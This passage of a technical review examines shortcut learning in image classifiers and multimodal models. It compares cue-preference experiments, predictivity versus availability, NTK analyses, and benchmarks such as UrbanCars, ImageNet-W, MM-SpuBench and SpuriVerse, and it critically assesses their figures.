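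The counts also depend on how the experiment defined each cue. A network can recognise a pure red, green or blue shape on black from the average colour of the whole picture. Orientation required a different rule for each shape, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse does not. Telling upright bars from flat ones would probably take far fewer than 273,000 numbers.

### Different toy images, different orders

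Three other studies ran similar tests with artificial images. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, correlated two cues at a time from colour, shape and texture. Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021), in *DiagViB-6*, compared all pairs of six properties of a handwritten digit. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, defined each class by two features, such as a blue circle and a plus sign, and then showed the network pairs of features from different classes.

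| Study | Cues | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scimeca and colleagues | Colour, scale, shape, orientation | Colour far ahead, orientation last |
| Hermann and Lampinen | Colour, shape, texture | Colour over shape, shape over texture |
| Eulig and colleagues | Position, hue, lightness, scale, shape, texture | Position used most, texture never used |
| Wolff and Wolff | Colour, shape, texture | No order once each covers the same area |

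Wolff and Wolff's experiments cast doubt on the other results. They gave one colour, one shape and one texture a large area, and another of each a small area. A ResNet-18 followed the large features, whatever their kind, and its preference reversed when the sizes were swapped. The network followed both colours less when the blue circle's colour was blended towards green, or when the blue varied from picture to picture. An experimenter could therefore make colour the most or least preferred cue by choosing three very different colours or three similar ones.

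Eulig and colleagues acknowledge this problem, calling their choice of values arbitrary and saying that their work doesn't measure how well a property can serve as a shortcut in general. Their textures were also hard to tell apart. Even with no competing cue, a ResNet-18 identified texture correctly only 62% of the time, compared with at least 99% for the other five properties, so it is unsurprising that texture came last.

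Unlike the other studies, Hermann and Lampinen measured how well a simple classifier could read each cue from a network's internal activations. The cue that was easiest to read after training was also the easiest to read from an untrained network, so the preference partly existed before the network had seen any labels. But how strongly a network represents a cue does not show how much the network uses that cue. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a network to report an easy feature and a hard one through separate outputs. The network learned both perfectly, yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in its last hidden layer. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

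### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues' *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* separates two properties that determine which cue a network uses. Predictivity is how reliably a cue indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily the network can extract the cue from the input. The equal-cue experiments hold predictivity constant, so any preference for one cue must come from availability.

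To vary the two independently, the researchers generated data from two hidden numbers, a shortcut feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$. Each tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. If the sign of a feature matches the class 90% of the time, its predictivity is 0.9. The network never receives these two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers:

$$x=\alpha_s z_s w_s+\alpha_c z_c w_c$$

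$w_s$ and $w_c$ are random lists of 100 numbers that spread each feature over the input. The factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how strongly each feature appears, so raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut more available without making it more reliable.

Using the shortcut is not always a mistake in this set-up, because it carries real information about the class. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare the network with the best possible classifier for the same data. They define reliance as how closely the answers follow the shortcut alone, minus how closely they follow the core feature alone. Then:

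$$\text{shortcut bias}=\text{reliance}_{\text{network}}-\text{reliance}_{\text{best classifier}}$$

For example, if the network's reliance is 0.3 and the best classifier's is −0.2, the shortcut bias is 0.5.

In one setting, the core feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%. The best classifier then gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. Making the shortcut 64 times as strong in the input doesn't change this, because the best classifier divides the shortcut's value by 64. The trained networks did not compensate in this way and relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier did. Deeper networks relied on it more than shallow ones. When the shortcut was sufficiently more available than the core feature, it outweighed the core feature despite being less reliable.

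Hermann and Lampinen had found a similar trade-off with a different kind of availability. Each input to their network was 32 zeros and ones and contained an easy feature, which a single layer can extract, and a hard one, which requires several layers. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it predicted the correct label only 80% of the time and the hard feature did so 90% of the time.

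### Pixel area

Hermann and colleagues then turned the two hidden numbers into pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape depended on one of the numbers. The circle represented the shortcut and covered one to five times as many pixels as the square. When the two shapes were equally reliable, a ResNet-18's bias towards the shortcut grew with the size of the circle. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards it even if it was less reliable.

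Networks may rely on backgrounds partly because backgrounds often cover more of the picture than the object does. Hermann and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water, with the bird type matching the label in 99% of training images. Enlarging the bird or removing pieces of the background made networks rely more on the bird. Removing background is the cleaner test because the bird stays the same. Turning the background grey, blurring it or adding noise to it also shifted reliance towards the bird, so area was not the only factor.

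The large area that texture covers may also contribute to ImageNet networks' preference for it. Doubling an object's width doubles the length of its outline but quadruples its surface, and in the standard cue-conflict images the texture covers the background as well. When Wolff and Wolff made everything outside the object white in those images, a ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 66.3% without retraining. It rose to 87.7% when they also halved the object's size. However, a white background makes the outline clearer, so the change adds information about shape as well as removing texture.

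### What the theory proves

Hermann and colleagues also analysed the trade-off mathematically, using the neural tangent kernel. This function measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In very wide networks it stays nearly constant during training, which makes the final network much easier to calculate.

They compared a linear network, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, with a network that has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The linear network is equally sensitive to both features, however available each one is. The ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's availability and $\mu$ is its average distance from zero within a class, which increases with predictivity. If two features are equally predictive, the ReLU network is always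 more sensitive to the more available one. It becomes more sensitive to a shortcut that is right 85% of the time than to a core feature that is right 90% of the time once the shortcut is about 1.24 times as available.

The proof assumes very wide, fully connected two-layer networks and examples that lie close to their class average. It also replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a simpler approximation. The difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but not a useful estimate of its size.

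The result concerns the whole distribution of data. In practice, a linear network trained on a small sample, like the model of Puli and colleagues, can still rely on an enlarged cue and memorise the exceptions.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, used the same kernel to study how fast a network learns each feature. They split the network's output into independent patterns, each with a number $\lambda_i$ called its eigenvalue. After training for time $t$ at learning rate $\eta$, the share of pattern $i$ that the network has yet to learn is:

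$$e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$$

By the time the network has learned over 99% of a pattern with an eigenvalue of 10, it has learned only about 40% of a pattern with an eigenvalue of 1. In the model, the data form clusters, and the patterns that match the largest clusters have the largest eigenvalues. If 95% of waterbirds appear on water, those pictures form a large cluster, and the network learns that cluster's features first.

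Lim and colleagues show that the other patterns may never catch up, since even a fully trained linear network can give the large clusters more weight. Suppose two clusters contain 45% and 5% of the data, and their centres are equally far from zero and at right angles to each other. If the scatter around the centres is as large as their distance from zero, the network gives the larger cluster about 6.5 times the weight of the smaller one. With tightly packed clusters, the two weights are almost equal.

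This seems to contradict the finding that linear networks are unbiased only because the two papers measure reliance on a shortcut differently. Hermann and colleagues count only reliance caused by availability, while Lim and colleagues count any influence of the shortcut, including influence it has because it is common in the data.

Lim and colleagues also measured availability in a pretrained ResNet-18, by how well a set of labels matched the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. On Waterbirds and CelebA, shortcut labels were more available than the correct ones. This result is partly circular, because the researchers chose the shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions. A test on handwritten digits with a patch in the corner partly avoids this problem. Widening the patch from 1 to 7 pixels made it more available, which agrees with the experiments on pixel area.

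### Reliability early in training

A cue's predictivity can change during training, for example when developers adapt a general network to a narrower dataset. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested whether the early phase has a lasting effect. They laid a faint texture over small photographs from ten classes and varied how often the texture matched the label. They then continued training with a texture that always matched. The test pictures combined an object from one class with the texture of another. These are averages over a small CNN and a ResNet-18:

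| Early match between texture and label | Object named, before second phase | Texture followed, before second phase | Object named, after one pass | Texture followed, after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 29.0% | 1.7% | 94.1% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 99.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |

Networks relied less on texture if it was unreliable early in training, but a single pass through the second training set removed most of that benefit. After 48 passes, every network followed the texture completely. Contrary to the paper's title, the texture's reliability in these photographs mattered more in the latest phase of training than in the early phase.

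Park and colleagues also trained new final classifiers on fixed, pretrained encoders, with a texture that always matched the label. With the faintest overlay, they named the object in 28.2% of the pictures where texture and object conflicted, and with the strongest in 7.8%. The texture was equally reliable in both cases, so the difference fits the idea that a cue's availability affects whether a network uses it. Degrading the training pictures while leaving the texture predictive did not help.

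### A cue's influence within one forward pass

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied how a trained network processes a cue as a picture passes through its layers. They ran each picture through the network twice, once with the cue and once without it. At a chosen layer, they replaced the first run's internal numbers at the cue's location with those from the second run. If the network's score for its original answer is 8 with the cue, 3 without it and 4 after the replacement, the replacement has removed 4 of the 5 points the cue added, or 80% of its effect.

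In early layers, the replacement undid most of the effect. In later layers it did little, because information about the cue had spread to other parts of the picture. This change happened at a median point 57% to 66% of the way through the network, depending on the network and dataset. In the paper's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, "removed" means removed from only part of the network's calculation, while the cue stays in the picture.

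A vision transformer that classifies from its class token must move information out of the patches, so some loss of local control is unavoidable. Replacing the patches later cannot change the information already in the token. Knowing when this transfer happens can still help correct errors. Wang and Lu trained a module that rebuilds the cue's location before the transfer, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 75.8% to 93.8%. Using the same layer for every image gave 91.4%, and both methods require the cue's location as input.

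### From toy images to photographs

Together, the four toy studies compare only five of the nine kinds of cue: colour, texture, shape, scale and orientation. The lightness of a digit is at best a rough stand-in for lighting. None ranks background, co-occurring objects or viewpoint against the rest. The circle and square come closest to co-occurring objects, since they are two separate things in the same picture.

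Networks relied on texture least in two of the toy studies, yet ImageNet networks classify cue-conflict images by texture. The toy textures were small or hard to distinguish, while in photographs fur and scales cover most of an animal and differ clearly between many classes. Colour is also less reliable in photographs than in DSprites, because lighting changes it and many objects come in several colours.

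Toy images can also make shortcuts look easier to prevent than they are. Eulig and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images in which hue always matched the digit's shape, and it identified almost none of the shapes correctly when tested on images without that match. Breaking the match in 5% of the training images raised accuracy to 98%. Waterbirds has about the same share of exceptions, but ordinary training still leaves a large gap between average and worst-group accuracy. Waterbirds is a much smaller dataset, and birds are harder to tell apart than digits, so the core feature is less available.

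Even a ranking of cues from photographs would show only which cues a network prefers, not which it relies on. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) also points out this limit of conflict tests. The most transferable result of the equal-cue experiments is that reliability alone does not determine which cue a network learns. The evidence from Waterbirds supports this for backgrounds, but not a fixed order of cues with colour at the top.

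## Overlapping cues in real datasets

Researchers could vary one cue at a time in the toy experiments because they drew every pixel, but they can rarely do this with photographs. A photograph of a cow on a beach differs from one of a cow in a pasture in scenery, light, surrounding colours and perhaps distance to the camera. Hosseini and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% in unusual settings such as a warehouse. A street has a different background from a warehouse, but also parked cars and daylight, so the 13-point difference can't be attributed to one kind of cue.

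The table lists six pairs of cue types that often change together. Each row gives an invented example and a test that would help separate the two.

| Overlapping kinds | Example picture | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Background and co-occurring object | A hydrant on a street with parked cars | Erase the cars and keep the street. If accuracy stays the same, the network did not need the cars. |
| Texture and colour | A ladybird's red, spotted back | Turn the red to grey and keep the spots equally visible. An error now points to colour. |
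| Colour and lighting | A white shirt at sunset | Photograph the shirt in white light, then tint only the shirt orange. If the error returns, the shirt's apparent colour is enough to cause it. |
| Scale and viewpoint | A bus seen from a high drone | Fly lower at the same angle. If the error remains when the bus is large, viewpoint is the likelier cause. |
| Orientation and viewpoint | A chair lying on its back | Rotate the photograph. If no rotation restores the right label, the change in visible surfaces is the likelier cause. |
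| Texture and local shape | The scales of a pine cone | Show one enlarged scale, then a patch of many. If only the patch works, the network needs the repetition. |

Most of these tests require new or edited pictures. The alternative is to label every cue in existing photographs and balance the labels, but Hirota and colleagues point out that colour and background are hard to label fully and to balance between groups of people. Generating balanced pictures by computer can introduce new biases.

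### Labelling what differs in ImageNet

*ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) labelled how all 50,000 of ImageNet's validation images and 12,000 of its training images differ from typical images of their class. Trained annotators compared each image with three from its class that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the highest confidence, and ticked which of 16 factors made it different.

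The factors resemble the nine kinds of shortcut but are divided differently. "Pose" covers both orientation and viewpoint, while "texture" (a sheared sheep) is separate from "pattern" (a striped object). Some factors have no counterpart among the nine, such as an object blocking the view or an unusual subcategory (a minivan among cars).

The annotators could tick several factors and also described the differences in words. A program then chose the ticked factor closest to that description as the main difference. These are the counts for ten of the factors in the validation pictures:

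| Factor | Pictures that differ in it | Pictures where it is the main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 39,862 | 15,031 |
| Background | 35,467 | 14,743 |
| Pattern | 15,401 | 5,938 |
| Colour | 12,995 | 6,138 |
| Subcategory | 3,606 | 586 |
| Smaller object | 2,866 | 1,449 |
| Shape | 1,889 | 675 |
| Texture | 878 | 283 |
| Darker | 515 | 123 |
| Brighter | 95 | 45 |

The annotators ticked an average of about 2.4 of the 16 factors per picture. Pose differed in 80% of the pictures and background in 71%, so at least half the pictures differed in both. Some factors also tended to occur together, such as colour and pattern, or shape and subcategory.

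To find out which factors go with mistakes, Idrissi and colleagues calculated an error ratio:

$$\text{error ratio}=\frac{1-\text{accuracy on pictures with the factor}}{1-\text{accuracy on all pictures}}$$

A vision transformer with 84% accuracy had an error rate just over twice its overall rate on pictures that differed mainly in texture, subcategory or objects that block the view. For texture, it misclassified about a third of the pictures, compared with 16% of all pictures. But there are only 283 pictures that differed mainly in texture, so they account for about 95 of its roughly 8,000 errors.

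The ratio for pose was below 1, which seems to contradict the experiments with overturned buses, but ImageNet contains few objects in such extreme positions. Pictures that differ mainly in pose are also probably among the easier ones, because nothing else about them is more unusual.

Idrissi and colleagues studied 2,200 models and found similar weaknesses across designs and training methods. Part of this similarity may come from ImageNet's labels, which are less accurate for the same factors on which the models do poorly. A high ratio may also reflect an invariance failure rather than a shortcut.

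Idrissi and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 repeatedly, altering the colours of the training pictures by a different amount each time. Stronger alterations lowered the error ratios for colour and for dark pictures, but raised the ratio for pose by a few hundredths. Blurring the training pictures improved results for texture but also worsened them for pose. They conclude that training against one kind of variation can make a network more sensitive to an unrelated one.

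The ratio is weak evidence for this, because it can rise without any new errors. Suppose a network makes 200 errors on 1,000 pictures, including 48 on the 300 pictures that differ mainly in pose. Its ratio for pose is 16% / 20% = 0.80. If colour training then corrects ten errors on other pictures, the overall error rate falls to 19% and the ratio for pose rises to 0.84, even though the network makes the same mistakes on pose as before. The error rates would show whether colour training did any harm.

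### Two planted cues

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) planted two cues in the same pictures to see how they interact. Each image in their dataset, UrbanCars, has a car in the centre, another object on the right and a pasted background. The network must classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object beside them, such as a hydrant. Country cars appear with country roads and with animals such as cows at the same rates. The two cues are independent within each class, and the test set contains every combination equally often.

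A ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 97.6% on images with the same mix of combinations as the training set. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was unusual, 11.2 points lower when only the co-occurring object was unusual, and 69.2 points lower when both were. Its accuracy in the last case was therefore 28.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The training proportions help to explain why the two losses don't simply add up. An alley favours "urban" by 19 to 1 and a cow favours "country" by 19 to 1, so together they cancel out and only the vehicle indicates the class. An alley and a hydrant together favour "urban" by 361 to 1, even when the vehicle is a truck. An experiment that changed only the background would have missed most of the network's dependence on the two cues.

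Li and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcuts. The table compares ordinary training with SUBG, which drops training images until the groups are equal in size, and with Last Layer Ensemble, the paper's own method. The last three columns give the change in accuracy from the usual mix, in percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy on usual mix | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
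|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Balanced for background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balanced for object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Balanced for both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Balancing the background removed that shortcut but more than tripled the accuracy lost when the object was unusual. Balancing the object instead removed the object shortcut but increased the accuracy lost when the background was unusual. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

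They describe the remaining shortcut as amplified, but the network may not have given it any more weight. The test with an unusual object keeps the usual background, which helps the ordinary network partly make up for the misleading object. A network that ignores the background doesn't get this help. This explanation is consistent with the results, since the network balanced for background lost about 36 points with an unusual object whichever background the image had. Testing the cars with each object on a plain background would show whether the object's own influence had grown. Either way, a developer who fixed only the background would get a classifier that is much worse with unusual objects.

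Balancing both cues worked, but it left only about 1% of the training pictures, because so few of them combine an unusual background with an unusual object. Last Layer Ensemble avoids this loss by training a separate final layer on each kind of altered picture, such as cars with swapped backgrounds, and another layer that estimates which alteration a new picture resembles. Developers still have to know which cues to alter.

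Methods that infer the cue from a partly trained network had a different problem, which was that the shortcut they reduced could depend largely on when that network's training stopped. After one pass through the training data, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of the test-like validation pictures and the extra object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. One such method, Just Train Twice, gives extra weight to the pictures that the partly trained network got wrong. Starting from one pass, it reduced the accuracy drop caused by an unusual background to 8.1 points but increased the drop caused by an unusual object to 13.3. Starting from two passes, the drops were 23.3 and 5.3 points.

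### The carton watermark

Li and colleagues also found an unplanned cue in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, with the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the validation pictures of cartons have this watermark, and a ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of all validation pictures.

To test the effect, the researchers created ImageNet-W by laying a transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut", over every validation picture. The ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. In one example, a goldfish with the watermark was classified as a "carton". Across all the models tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points.

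The increase on cartons is good evidence of a shortcut, because covering part of an object should normally make it harder to recognise. The overall drop in accuracy is weaker evidence, because the watermark probably also caused errors by hiding details. The ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, while accuracy fell by 26.7 points.

The evidence that CLIP relies on the watermark is weaker. Its accuracy on cartons rose by 12 points, but ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the gain amounts to six pictures. With OpenAI's version, the average probability of "carton" across all classes hardly changed. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a collection of web pictures used to train other versions of CLIP, so the cue is at least present in much larger datasets.

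Fixing one shortcut also affected others on ImageNet, though much less than in UrbanCars. Training on pictures with altered textures reduced the accuracy drop on stylised pictures from 69.4 to 64.0 points, but increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three pictures.

### How MM-SpuBench applies the nine kinds

UrbanCars and ImageNet-W each start with a known cue, whereas MM-SpuBench, the source of the nine kinds, starts with classification errors and then assigns cues to them. Its pictures come from ObjectNet and several difficult versions of ImageNet, including drawings and artificially damaged photographs. It uses pictures that a CLIP model misclassified while still ranking the right class fairly high. ObjectNet pictures could enter the final set of 2,400 questions only if the right class ranked sixth to tenth, a rule meant to exclude wrong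 labels and pictures with too little visible information.

GPT-4V then received each picture with its true label and CLIP's wrong labels. It was instructed to name the spurious correlation, choosing at most two of the nine kinds, and to write a multiple-choice question about the object. For a picture of a boot in a bathroom, it wrote a question about what is next to the hygiene products, with options including "a footwear object" and "a container for liquids".

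The instructions required GPT-4V to choose a kind of spurious correlation from a list, even if CLIP had failed for another reason, such as a blurred picture. The researchers removed questions that conflicted with human knowledge, but a sensible question can still be labelled with the wrong kind of correlation.

These are the scores of three models from 2023 and 2024, without special prompting:

| Kind | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus |
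|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurring objects | 85.3% | 83.9% | 83.7% |
| Lighting | 84.9% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Background | 83.6% | 80.6% | 80.4% |
| Texture and noise | 82.4% | 81.1% | 76.1% |
| Orientation | 81.4% | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Shape | 73.4% | 67.2% | 67.8% |
| Colour | 72.7% | 69.4% | 66.7% |
| Viewpoint | 70.4% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| Relative size | 67.6% | 60.9% | 64.8% |

Relative size and viewpoint are among the hardest kinds, as the paper states. Colour ranks between sixth and eighth for these three models, which doesn't match the paper's statement that models do better on background and colour.

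Small differences in the table mean little. Judging from the reported percentages, the test has only about 53 questions on lighting, 70 on orientation and 81 on viewpoint, so one lighting question changes a score by almost two points. GPT-4V had the highest average score, but it also wrote the questions. Models such as LLaVA may be at a disadvantage because they use the same CLIP encoder as the selection step.

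The lack of matched pictures without the cue is a larger problem. GPT-4V's score of 67.6% on relative size might mean that unusual sizes mislead it, or that these objects are hard to identify at any size. Distinguishing these explanations would require pictures of the same objects at their normal size. When a picture has two kinds of cue, we can't tell from a wrong answer which one mattered, if either did.

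Naming the kind of shortcut in the prompt and asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help consistently. It raised GPT-4V's average from 80.9% to 83.2% but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 58.1% to 47.9%. If some of the names were wrong, that could help explain the mixed results.

In a later revision, Ye and co-authors describe the dataset as human-verified and add a measure based on the likelihood of a model's answers. Human checks make the labels more trustworthy, but a person looking at a single picture can't tell how the model would have answered without the cue.

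### SpuriVerse and its six categories

SpuriVerse comes closer to a proper comparison. Yang and colleagues began with 11,225 image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious correlations, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each of these cases, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it. For example, if an umbrella had led the model to answer "rainy", both sets would show sunny days, but only one set would include umbrellas.

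The 30-point criterion described earlier left 124 cases. With ten pictures in each set, a model passes if it gets at least three more right without the cue than with it. A model that is right 70% of the time on both sets would pass by chance about 11% of the time, and at least one of three such models would pass about 30% of the time if their errors were independent. Since 64% of the cases passed, chance may explain some of them but not most.

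The next table gives accuracy on the original photographs, on the generated pictures with the cue, and on ordinary questions from the same sources:

| Model | Original photographs | Generated, with cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
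| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models tested scored below chance on the original photographs, as expected if the cues lead them to wrong answers. A small open model had the best score, 35.0%, although the abstract attributes it to closed models. GPT-4o's score is low by design because the photographs were chosen from those it got wrong.

The last column covers a random sample of questions, not the matched pictures without the cue. The gap between columns therefore includes any difference in difficulty, and it overstates the effect of the cue alone if the selected questions are harder. The matched pictures were used to select the cases but not in the paper's main comparison.

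Warning GPT-4o about spurious features raised its accuracy on the original photographs from 16.1% to 41.9% and hardly affected its ordinary accuracy. Training had a stronger effect on Llama 3.2 11B. After training on generated pictures with some of the cues, its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 80.0% on photographs with cues it had not trained on, but fell from 73.4% to 56.8% on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that models rely on shortcuts for part of their normal accuracy. The model may also have learned a new shortcut of avoiding the obvious answer, because the answer suggested by the cue is always wrong in those training pictures. That shortcut would work well on SpuriVerse and badly elsewhere.

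Yang and colleagues had GPT-4.5 sort the 124 cases into six categories and checked the result by hand. The match with the nine kinds is only partial:

| SpuriVerse category | Example of an error | Closest of the nine kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Object co-occurrences | Someone walking with ski poles is "skiing" | Co-occurring objects |
| Contextual cues | Someone near a lake is "wet" | Background |
| Physical properties | A scarf is a "stuffed toy" | Texture, perhaps colour |
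| Visual resemblance | A mannequin is a "person" | Shape, in part |
| Visual predominance | A person jumping in the centre distracts from one sitting in the corner | None; scale in part |
| Spatial relationships | Two people's legs are close together, so one is "kicking" | None; orientation in part |

Visual predominance is the largest category, with 37.1% of the cases, but it does not really fit any of the nine kinds. Size can make something stand out, but so can movement or a central position. Some of the mismatch comes from the questions, which are often about what people are doing rather than what an object is.

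SpuriVerse has no category for lighting or viewpoint. This may be due to its selection method, which requires a feature that suggests a wrong answer and that an image generator can add to a scene. An umbrella meets both conditions more easily than a steep camera angle does. The lack of these categories doesn't prove that models never use lighting or viewpoint as a shortcut.

### Cues outside the list

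The carton watermark does not fit well into any of the nine kinds. Someone added it after taking the photograph, so it is neither background nor an object in the scene. A network can also classify a picture by other text embedded in it. Calling such text a "co-occurring object" would stretch the term, and the usual tests for co-occurring objects might miss it, since an object detector is designed to find things in the scene.

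Spurious cues in medical images can be co-occurring objects, such as the metal token in the pneumonia example, or text added to the image, such as a hospital's name printed in the corner. Li and colleagues cite models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays that got much worse without cues such as hospital tags. A ruler beside a mole would also be a co-occurring object. If doctors mostly measure the moles that worry them, the ruler will predict cancer, and a network could learn to detect rulers.

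An object's position in the frame, which was the shortcut in the star-and-moon experiment, may contribute to SpuriVerse's visual predominance. Annotators labelled location and pose separately in ImageNet-X's training images, but Idrissi and colleagues merged the two to match the validation labels, so their figures for pose can't show how much location matters.

Frequency patterns overlap with the nine kinds of cue. Any picture is a sum of waves, in which slow waves form the broad areas of light and dark and fast waves form the fine detail. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, removed one frequency at a time from the pictures of a class and ranked the frequencies by how much removing them worsened a network's performance. When they kept only the top 5%, the network could still recognise a container ship and a Siamese cat. When they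 kept only those same frequencies in pictures of other classes, the network's answers shifted towards those two classes.

Wang and colleagues found that such a set of frequencies can correspond to a texture, a shape or a colour. The same shortcut can therefore be described both by its frequencies, which are the signal a network uses, and by one of the nine kinds, which describe what a person sees in the picture. Frequencies can also help predict what a network learns early. In a ten-class version of ImageNet, zebras had unusually strong middle and high frequencies, while hummingbirds were weak at almost all frequencies. A ResNet-18 learned to distinguish these two classes sooner than most of the others. In artificial pictures, it first learned the class with the most distinctive frequencies, even when those were the highest ones. Fine detail can therefore be easy for a network to use if it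 separates the classes well.
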